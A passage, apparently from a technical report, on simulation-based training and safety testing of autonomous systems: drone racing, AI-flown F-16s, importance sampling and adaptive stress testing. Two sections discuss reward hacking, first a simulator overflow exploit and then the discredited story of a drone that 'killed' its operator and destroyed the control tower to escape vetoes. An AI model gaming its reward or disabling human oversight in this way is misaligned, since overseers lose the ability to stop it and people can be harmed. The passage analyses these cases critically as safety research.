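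A human flew the aircraft in those tests, so a learned policy might still expose a weakness the pilot missed. A filter also needs data on where the danger is. It can hold an aircraft above a minimum altitude, but it can't stop a truck for a pedestrian no sensor has detected.

### Varying the simulator and measuring the machine

A policy can do well in simulation and fail on the real machine because the simulator has the physics or the images wrong. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by changing the simulator's settings from episode to episode. For the truck, engineers might vary the load from none to ten tonnes, the grip from ice to dry gravel, and the colour of the light from dawn to noon. If the ranges are wide enough, reality should look to the policy like one more variation. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

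E_φ∼p[J(π, φ)]

where φ is one set of simulator settings, p is the distribution from which engineers draw them, and J(π, φ) is the average total reward that the policy π earns under those settings.

The usual drawback of randomisation is extra caution. A truck that can't tell whether it is on ice has to brake early everywhere. Randomisation also can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. If simulated dust never sticks to the lens, varying the dust density won't teach the truck to cope with a dirty lens.

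*System identification* means measuring the real machine and tuning the simulator to match. For the truck, engineers could measure its stopping distances from several speeds on several surfaces, then choose the friction values that reproduce those distances in the simulator.

Swift's designers relied on this method. They fitted their model of air resistance to real flight data and modelled how the battery's voltage changes under load. Their copy of the drone's motor controller predicted the real one's commands with less than 1% error.

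The designers then flew the real drone through the course for about 50 seconds while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and found two kinds of error. The drone's estimates of its own position drifted in a partly random way, so they fitted a statistical model that produced a new but similar drift in each episode. Errors in the predicted acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the simulator corrected them using the five most similar recorded moments. The policy was ready after another 20 million steps of training in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections brought almost no further improvement.

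Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with a policy trained by domain randomisation. In an idealised simulator, both completed the course. When the researchers made the simulated physics or the sensor errors more realistic, the randomised policy couldn't finish a single lap, but Swift could. The randomised policy improved when they gave it the same real data on sensor errors, but it still didn't finish reliably.

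This comparison is weak evidence against domain randomisation in general, because Swift's designers set up the competing method themselves and ran the test in simulation. Randomisation also tends to produce cautious behaviour, which is a handicap for a drone racing at its physical limits but less of a problem for a truck, which can slow down. System identification corrects only what engineers have measured, and Swift's corrections came from one type of drone on one course. Engineers can combine the methods by measuring the machine and then varying the settings around the measured values.

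### Swift against the champions

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The human pilots had a week to practise. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the champions, which supports the claim that a policy trained mostly in simulation can match champions at racing. It doesn't show that Swift is better than they are, because a coin tossed 25 times has about a one in five chance of coming up heads at least 15 times.

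Swift's losses are more relevant to dangerous scenarios because eight of the ten came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. The other two came from flying too slowly. None of the 31 numbers in the policy's observation describes the other drone, so no penalty could have taught the policy to avoid its opponent.

Because a crash ended each training episode, Swift also never practised flying after one. Human pilots can crash at full speed and still finish the race if the drone works. The same omission would be much more serious for the convoy truck. If every simulated run stops at impact, the truck never learns to stay still when a person is under its wheels.

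### From AlphaDogfight to a real F-16

DARPA began with simulated F-16s. Eight teams in its AlphaDogfight Trials had less than a year to develop software that could fly one in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. Software from Heron Systems, a small company, won, and Lockheed Martin's came second. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron's software then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

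The conditions favoured the software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the aircraft had only guns, and the software didn't have to follow the pilots' training rules, such as the ban on passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. The simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position, velocity and orientation, without sensor errors. An aircraft did damage just by keeping its opponent in a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. The result showed that software with perfect information could outmanoeuvre a very good pilot.

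When Pope and colleagues moved their dogfighting software to a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a simulated win into a loss. The team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two, which made the results consistent. Wind and sensor errors cause much larger differences in real flight, so a single simulated dogfight is weak evidence of how a particular real one would end.

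In December 2022, developers loaded their software onto the X-62A. DARPa's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several days of flights in which programs from four organisations flew the aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The results differed somewhat from those in simulation, but the team had no major problems. Using the X-62A let DARPA skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Skipping a stage makes a programme depend more on its remaining safeguards, in this case the pilot's ability to take control.

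The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the tests began with defensive flying and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between programs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software had practised in "billions" of simulations, and that developers added rules against overloading the airframe only before the live flights.

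*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The safety pilots could disengage the software independently but never had to during the dogfights.

That record is encouraging but small. Even if one unchanged program had made all 21 flights without a pilot stepping in, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that pilots need to step in on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. The team changed almost 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so there is less evidence for any single version.

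The Air Force and DARPA have also declined to say how often the software won. DARPA's programme manager told reporters the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely. The flights are better evidence of that than of the software's skill, because much of the safety came from the gradual build-up and the pilots on board.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A work still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. Flights in April 2026 addressed the lack of sensors. An AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A towards a T-38 training jet, and it completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The success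 rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. In a parallel series, the Test Pilot School integrated another supplier's program and tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI software had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the converted F-16s to test software for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. These fights will be harder to simulate than the 2020 dogfights because each aircraft will have much less information about where the others are.

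### Generated worlds and synthetic images

Someone has to program every effect in an ordinary simulator, from dust to the way a pedestrian turns. A *learned world model* is a neural network that learns these effects from recordings. It takes recent camera images and an action, such as braking, and predicts the next images. Engineers feed each prediction back in to produce the next, until they have simulated a whole drive. Nvidia released a family of these models, Cosmos, in January 2025 for developers of robots and driverless vehicles.

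World models are attractive for rare events because engineers can alter an ordinary recording, for example by adding snow to a dry street or having a child run out from behind a parked van. A policy can train in the generated world with the same loop of observation, action, reward and update.

Rare events are also rare in the recordings. A model trained on thousands of hours of wet roads and a few minutes of ice may generate convincing images of ice but show a truck stopping as it would on a wet road. Engineers can look up and correct the friction value in an ordinary simulator, but a neural network may have no such value to find. Generated scenes are therefore safer for training a truck to recognise a child in snow than for training it when to brake, unless engineers compare the generated stopping distances with real ones.

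Developers of military drones also lack examples. They may have only a few photographs of a new enemy vehicle, and none of it under netting in snow. A graphics program can render thousands of images, and every label is correct because the program placed the vehicle in the scene. It can also render things that the drone must not attack, such as an ambulance beside the vehicle. But if rendered vehicles have slightly sharper edges than their surroundings, the recognition software may learn to rely on those edges, which real vehicles don't have.

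Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning from the battlefield as they adapt to new threats. In federated training, each unit trains a copy of the software on its own recordings and shares the software changes instead of the recordings. This would let one unit's experience of a new jammer reach other units quickly. It would also leave less time to check whether the new version had become worse at something else, such as telling ambulances from trucks.

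### When training teaches the wrong lesson

Training adjusts a machine's behaviour to raise a score, which only approximates what the designers want. A truck that earns a point for every metre travelled in lane can collect as many points by circling a roundabout as by driving to the depot.

Swift's progress reward avoids this problem. At each step, the reward is proportional to the drone's previous distance to the gate minus its new distance. Adding up these differences on the way to a gate cancels the intermediate distances and leaves only the starting distance minus the final one. A drone therefore gains no net reward by flying away from the gate and back.

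A policy can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from digital evolution, in which a computer makes varied copies of programs or designs, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats the process. Swift's training used a different method, but it also searched for high scores.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would stop an aircraft quickly but smoothly when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake. Programs scored higher when the landing put less stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

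Feldt expected this to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary program and began to suspect the physics simulator. It stored the braking force in a limited number of digits, and a force too large to fit rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999 miles. The evolved software braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, calculated no stress, and gave a perfect score to commands that could have torn the aircraft apart on a real carrier.

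Feldt caught the error because the results were too good. If the flaw had raised the success rate from 90 to 94 per cent, it would have looked like ordinary progress. Such subtle flaws are especially hard to notice in dangerous scenarios, where forces are extreme and engineers have few real measurements for comparison. It helps to watch replays and to run the finished policy in a second simulator with independently written physics. Lehman and colleagues point out that a search that exploits a bug also helps engineers by revealing it. Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolution to test software.

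### The drone that "attacked" its operator

In June 2023, a story about a military drone briefly drew wide attention to reward flaws. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) traces how the story spread and was then discredited. On 1 June, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He said the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could call off its strikes. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When its trainers told it not to do that, it destroyed the control tower the operator used to stop it.

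An Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that they wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The original story was withdrawn within a day, but it had already spread worldwide.

The story is therefore not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has attacked its operator. It does illustrate how a badly designed reward can favor harmful behavior. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each radar it destroys, and the operator calls off three strikes out of ten. An obedient drone earns 70 points, while a drone without an operator earns 100. Killing the operator therefore raises the score if the penalty for it is less than 30 points. If the designers make that penalty large, the drone can still gain 30 points by destroying the tower that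 relays the operator's orders.

The designers could award 10 points for every cancelled strike as well. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator, but it could get full points by choosing targets the operator was certain to refuse.

Besides a bad reward, this behaviour requires a simulator that represents the operator as something a missile can hit and the tower as something that carries the operator's orders. The policy then has to try attacking them during training and collect more points as a result. The AlphaDogfight simulator modelled aircraft and had no operator on the ground, so a policy trained there could not have learned to attack or spare one.

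Wood argues that even if the story had been true, it would have been no reason to stop developing such weapons. Testers run simulations to find this kind of behaviour, and a drone that attacked its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. If every failure in a test causes a public outcry, developers have a reason to hide failures. Critics of autonomous weapons argued that the episode still showed an urgent need for international law to guarantee meaningful human control. Wood replies that the imaginary drone was already under human control, because an operator could veto its attacks.

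His reply is correct about the veto, but in the thought experiment the veto worked only while the operator was alive and the tower was standing. Wood is right that testing could expose this problem, if the testers simulate the operator, the tower and the veto, and let the drone try to disable all three.

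## How testers search for rare failures

Training doesn't eliminate every failure, so testers have to find the rest. The simplest method, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, is to draw scenarios at random, with each condition as common as it is in the real world, and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but when failures are rare, the machine works correctly in almost every run.

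### Why random runs waste effort

Let μ be the probability of failure in one run. If testers make n random runs, the typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of μ, is

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

Here nμ is the expected number of failures. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the convoy truck hits the pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000, testers need about 10 million runs. At 20 seconds each, one computer running in real time would take more than six years, and in all but about 100 runs the truck would do nothing wrong. (About 300,000 failure-free runs would support the claim that the rate is no higher than this, but measuring the rate takes more.)

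The number of simulations needed rises quickly as the failure becomes rarer or the estimate has to be more precise. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of 10 billion simulations to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a 1 per cent error.

### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of these runs by simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then counting each failure for less. This is *importance sampling*, and its estimate is

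μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and F is 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w divides p(x), the probability of the scenario in the world, by q(x), the probability that the testers gave it.

Suppose the truck hits the pedestrian whenever thick dust and jamming coincide, and never otherwise. Thick dust occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and jamming, independently, in one in 100, so the failure probability is one in 100,000. The testers simulate thick dust in half their runs and jamming in a fifth, which makes the truck fail in 10 per cent of them. Each failure then has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.2) = 0.0001. In 900 runs they can expect about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.0001/900, or one in 100,000. The typical error is √(0.9/90), or 10 per cent of the true value. If the testers simulated dust and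 jamming at their real rates, they would need about 10 million runs to get the same accuracy.

This is an ideal case, because the testers already knew what makes the truck fail and every failure had the same weight. In practice, they have to find a good q. With the *cross-entropy method*, they start with a looser definition of failure, such as the truck passing within 10 metres of the pedestrian. They shift q towards the scenarios that led to this, tighten the limit to 5 metres, and repeat until they reach collisions. The search can stall if collisions arise only from unlikely scenarios, because these have little influence on the earlier stages.

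### When the weights are wrong

The weights depend on p, which testers have to get from records or expert judgement. As with the convoy logs, if testers misjudge how often the enemy jams by a factor of ten, the estimate will be wrong by the same factor, and extra runs won't correct it.

Long scenarios can also make the weights vary widely. If q changes the odds at every step, the weight of a run is the product of all the ratios. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 1.05 at each step multiplies to about 17,000, while 0.95 multiplies to 0.000035, so one run can outweigh thousands of others. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities that vary, though a well-designed q reduces it. Testers can smooth or cap the weights, but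 if they use the altered weights in the final estimate, it is no longer correct on average.

The most dangerous error is to miss a whole group of failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting estimate can be much too low and still look precise. Suppose a drone crashes if a gust from the right exceeds 4 standard deviations or a gust from the left exceeds 3. If gusts follow a normal distribution, the crash probability is about 1.4 in 1,000. Testers who have noticed only the crashes from the right might centre their simulated gusts on 4 standard deviations from that side. A dangerous gust from the left would then appear about once in a trillion runs. Their estimate would settle near 3 in 100,000, about 44 times too low. The calculated margin of error would still be small because the runs they had seen would be consistent with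 one another.

The estimate is still correct on average, because every failure has some chance of appearing. But that average includes the one run in a trillion with an enormous weight, which the testers will almost certainly never see.

One remedy is to build q from several parts, each centred on a different group of failures, but testers have to find every group first. Arief and colleagues instead train a neural network to draw a boundary wide enough to contain all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, though a loose boundary puts it well above the true rate. The bound is guaranteed only if a failing scenario still fails when any of its conditions gets worse. That is plausible for thicker dust but false for a pedestrian's speed, since someone who runs may be across the road before the truck arrives.

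### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can also use a learning algorithm to look for dangerous conditions. In *adaptive stress testing*, the algorithm controls the *disturbances*, meaning everything in the surroundings that the testers allow to vary, such as gusts or the movements of other vehicles. A *disturbance model* gives the probability of each disturbance, and the algorithm searches for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in failure.

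The method's developers first used it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the developers tested prototypes and reported the results to the ACAS X team. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

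The search for one encounter went like this:

1. The simulator placed two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together, using a statistical model of radar records from US airspace.
2. For each simulated second, the learner chose a seed, a number that determines what the simulator's random-number generator produces. The seed thereby fixed the pilots' next manoeuvres.
3. The simulator moved the aircraft and returned the likelihood of those manoeuvres, the distance between the aircraft and whether they had come too close.
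4. The learner received the logarithm of the likelihood as its reward for that second. When the encounter ended, it received a bonus for a near collision, or lost points according to how far apart the aircraft had stayed.
5. The learner started the same encounter again and used the earlier results to choose better seeds. After 2,000 rounds, it returned the path with the highest total.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the most likely path to a near collision has the highest total. Suppose one path needs five manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.1. The logarithms add up to −11.5. Another path needs one manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 and four with a probability of 0.9, and the logarithms add up to −7.3. The second path is more likely, even though it includes the least likely manoeuvre.

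At each point in the encounter, the learner scored every seed it had tried there by adding c√(ln N/m) to the seed's average result. N is the number of visits to that point, m is the number of times the learner had tried that seed there, and c sets how much the learner explores. The added term kept the learner from settling on the first seed that worked. Choosing seeds also let the team test ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the encounter exactly.

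Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so a pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft by the time the climb began. In 100 searches with three aircraft, the team found 25 near collisions. Some occurred because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

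The 18 in 100 figure can't be read as a failure rate, because the encounters started out dangerous and the learner had 2,000 attempts to make each one worse. Across about six million random encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. Those figures support the claim that ACAS X is safer overall than TCAS, though the searches show how it can still fail.

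The team also ran both systems side by side to look for near collisions that only one of them would have. They started with 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths for each, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, only ACAS X failed. When they searched for the opposite, they found 39 where only TCAS failed. This kind of search is useful after a software update, because an update that is better on average can still fail in situations the old version handled.

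### Traffic that attacks the car under test

Adaptive stress testing produces likely failures but no failure rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines a learned adversary with importance weights to produce both. It builds on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which found that adding a few hostile moves to otherwise ordinary traffic greatly reduces the test miles needed. Keeping the hostile moves few also limits how much the weights vary, because the ratio of p to q is 1 whenever the traffic behaves normally.

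In the 2023 design, the simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At dangerous moments, a program picks the car best placed to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. During training, the network loses more points for crashes with larger weights. A large weight means that the crash is too rare in the test compared with ordinary traffic, so the network learns to make it more common.

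Most moments on a road contain no danger and teach the network nothing. Dense reinforcement learning deletes them from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers removed 99.3 per cent of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

The researchers compared how many tests each kind of traffic needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

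| Test | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

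For the last two rows, a real Lincoln MKZ drove around a track and reacted to simulated cars. The researchers put the overall speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

The best check on the method comes from the 400-metre highway, where the team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million of these tests. It crashed about 20,000 times as often in hostile traffic, but after weighting, the two rates agreed. The ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could miss a difference of about 20 per cent. A comparable check is not possible on the tracks because it would require driving a real car around one 25 million times.

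The speed-up figure also excludes the runs used to train the traffic. Those runs matter less if testers can reuse the trained traffic, which made tests of a second driving system about 1,000 times faster without retraining. A bad training method can still make the estimate wrong. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became much more common in training, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

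Feng and colleagues mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, which are two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scenario. Their crash rates therefore provide little information about the effects of other factors, such as weather.

### Ships, drones and language models

Researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to ships. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a learner to steer several ships at once into the path of a vessel with automatic collision avoidance. The learner chose the ships' waypoints and received a higher reward for setting up an interception, but a lower one if a ship changed course abruptly. The simulator combined components from different suppliers and hid their internal states, so the researchers gave the learner a memory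 of its past observations.

In their experiments, the trained learner worked across different traffic situations, and they could make it work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. That would save testers from starting over with each software update. As with ACAS X, the search produces a set of collisions, not a collision rate.

Some researchers now use language models to write the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop, so a company needn't send its designs to an outside provider. One model reads the machine's requirements and a description of its surroundings, then writes a scenario, such as an arrangement of obstacles. A second model criticises it, and the simulator runs and scores the revised version. If the score marks it as an edge case, a rare situation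 at the limits of what the machine is designed to handle, the first model writes similar ones. Otherwise it writes a different kind of scenario.

The researchers report that this produced more edge cases and exposed more hazards than the generation methods they compared it with. Finding more of them saves testers time but doesn't give them a failure rate. Importance sampling requires q, the probability of generating each scenario, and the probability that two language models will produce a particular arrangement of obstacles is very hard to calculate.

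*AutonomyLens*, a system described by Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), would do similar work for drone missions. A developer might describe a search for a missing person in a forested canyon, with gusts and weak satellite signals. A language model would turn this description into a simulation. If the drone lost track of the person near dense trees, the model would help explain why and propose variants, such as stronger gusts or earlier signal loss.

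AutonomyLens is an early design and has no test results yet. Its developers suggest that automation could reduce testing effort by 50 to 80 per cent, but this estimate comes from initial interviews with practitioners. They also warn that language models can produce false explanations for a failure, so they want developers to check each one against the recorded flight data. A wrong explanation could do more harm than a useless scenario, because engineers might repair the wrong part and consider the failure fixed.

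### An example, an estimate and a proof

Reports on simulated tests often confuse three results: an example of a failure, an estimate of how often failures happen, and a proof that there are none. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call the search for an example *falsification*. They treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, though it also produces an example. *Formal verification* means proving that a system is safe under all disturbances.

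| Result | What testers can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "In this simulator, the truck hits the pedestrian under these conditions." | How often this happens, and how else the truck fails |
| Estimate | "If conditions are as common as we assumed, the truck fails in about one encounter in 100,000, give or take 10 per cent." | Whether the assumed frequencies are right |
| Proof | "Under these assumptions, no scenario in the model makes the truck hit the pedestrian." | Whether the real truck and road meet the assumptions |

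One example refutes the claim that the truck never hits anyone, but a search that finds nothing proves very little. The learner found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Testers also can't put a search that finds no failures into the formula for failure-free trials, because the formula assumes random runs and the learner's 2,000 attempts at one encounter weren't random.

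Corso and colleagues describe a common practice of deeming a system safe if testers find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. The dispute is usually over whether the exploration was adequate. A tester who reports that a search found no failures should at least also report how many runs it made, what it could vary, and whether it found faults that the team had planted.

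*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops a guarantee about the sampling error in estimates made by importance sampling with a limited number of runs. The guarantee gives a limit on the error and the confidence that the limit holds. At 95 per cent confidence, the random choice of scenarios will push the error past the limit at most 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that the truck is safe 95 per cent of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the assumed frequencies.

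A proof can cover infinitely many scenarios without running any. If the truck takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from v metres per second is 0.5v + v²/10 metres. This increases with v, so at any speed up to 10 metres per second the truck stops within 15 metres and never reaches a stationary pedestrian detected at 15 metres or more. On a wet road where the truck brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 17.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and the proof doesn't apply because its braking assumption no longer holds.

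Real policies are much harder to analyze than this formula. According to Corso and colleagues, engineers can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this. Engineers often simplify the model or prove something about one part of the system, such as a filter that limits speed when visibility falls. For a complete system with a large neural network, testers can usually get only examples and estimates.

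### Failures outside the disturbance model

A search can find only the failures that its disturbances can produce. In the ACAS X simulator, the sensors had no errors and every pilot obeyed each instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a near collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the system. A long list of failures from such a search can make the testing look more complete than it is.

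Testers can reply that they base their disturbances on evidence. The model of pilots' manoeuvres came from a large body of radar data. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from the largest study of everyday driving, aiming to represent normal conditions and include high-risk ones. This answer is good for ordinary traffic but weaker where the machine itself changes how people behave. A pedestrian who sees no driver in the cab may wait longer, or step out sooner, than pedestrians do in records of human drivers.

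Testers can also respond by letting the search vary more things, but this slows the search and brings in failures that no machine could avoid, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. The disturbance model is supposed to rank those failures as unlikely, but its rankings can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. They judged these even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the effect of the real system's early warnings to pilots about nearby traffic.

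Language models might suggest disturbances that the testers didn't list, because they have read about far more accidents than any test team has. But a suggestion such as a dirty camera lens tests nothing until someone builds that effect into the simulator. (Factors that nobody thinks of at all are a problem for every kind of test.)

The objection also matters more for some results than for others. If the disturbance model has the wrong probability for jamming, an example of the jammed truck hitting a pedestrian is still a failure that engineers should fix. An estimate based on that probability, however, is wrong in proportion to the error. A proof may not need probabilities, but it covers only the disturbances it assumes.

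Military systems pose a further difficulty because an enemy chooses many of the disturbances. An army can measure how often dust occurs, but past rates of jamming stop being reliable once the enemy learns that jamming works and uses it whenever convoys are on the road. The most likely failure according to last year's records may therefore be a poor guide to the next attack. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that simulation methods proven in civilian industry still need validation under hostile conditions.

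For jamming, testers can specify what the enemy is capable of, such as the jammer's maximum power, possible positions and switch-on time, without estimating how likely each attack is. They can then search within those limits for the attack that does the most damage. This gives the army an example of an attack to prepare for rather than a failure rate, and the example remains useful if the enemy changes how often it attacks.

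## When a simulated result holds in the real world

A collision in a simulator predicts a collision on the road only if the simulator models its cause accurately. The same simulator can therefore have high fidelity for one test and low fidelity for another.

Suppose drivers can't tell a simulator's images of the convoy's road after rain from photographs, but its designers kept the friction of a dry road. The simulated truck still brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops from 10 metres per second in 15 metres. The real truck brakes at only 3 metres per second squared and needs almost 22 metres. The simulator may be good enough to test whether the camera detects a pedestrian in the wet, but it dangerously underestimates the truck's stopping distance. A crude simulator with grey boxes for houses and the right friction would predict that distance more accurately.

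A simulator with realistic images can still produce unrealistic radar data. Real radar picks up *clutter*, unwanted echoes from the ground, fences and wet leaves, which can hide a pedestrian's weak echo. A simulator without clutter makes pedestrians too easy to detect. Simulated people can also behave unrealistically. If a simulated operator cancels a drone's strike one second after a warning and a real operator takes four, a drone flying at 30 metres per second gets 90 metres closer to its target than it did in the simulation.

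### Where the gap comes from

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world. One cause is inaccurate simulation of physics, especially where objects touch. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested a low-cost robot arm on a real table and in a simulated copy. One task was to put an object in a plastic bin without moving the bin more than half an inch. One policy succeeded in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok found that the real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, a difference that could not be seen in the images. The arm therefore easily knocked the real bin out of place, which largely explained the low real scores on the bin tasks.

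Sensors and software timing also differ between simulation and the real world. Real sensors pick up dirt, glare and electrical noise. In one of Hickok's systems, a language model wrote code to control the arm and called a learned policy to grasp objects. The simulator paused while the language model computed, but the real arm held still while time passed. A typical real attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for the learned policy alone. Nothing else on the table moves during that delay, but a pedestrian in front of a truck would keep moving.

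Engineers can narrow these gaps by measuring the real machine, or use domain randomisation to make a policy less sensitive to them. People are harder to measure because they react to the machine, and an enemy has a reason to widen the gaps. If a drone recognises vehicles less reliably in reality than in its tests, the enemy gains by finding out which conditions cause this and creating them more often.

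### Measuring the agreement

The most direct check is to run the same policy from the same starting conditions in both worlds. Testers can then compare the results in several ways, and a simulator may do well on one comparison and badly on another. Here are invented results for two delivery robots:

| Robot | Collisions in 1,000 simulated runs | Collisions in 1,000 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 |
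| B | 20 | 80 |

The simulator correctly shows that A is safer than B. But if the limit is 30 collisions in 1,000 runs, both robots pass in simulation and fail in reality. Simulation also makes B look twice as dangerous as A, when B actually has only a third more collisions. The simulator is therefore accurate enough for a buyer who has to choose one of the robots, but not for an official who has to decide whether either may go on the pavement.

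*Mean bias error* measures how far the levels are off. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, defines it as

MBE = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the simulated success rate, Rᵢ is the real one and N is the number of comparisons. Robot A succeeds in 99 per cent of simulated runs and 94 per cent of real ones, and B in 98 and 92 per cent, so the simulator is too optimistic by 5.5 percentage points on average.

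The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

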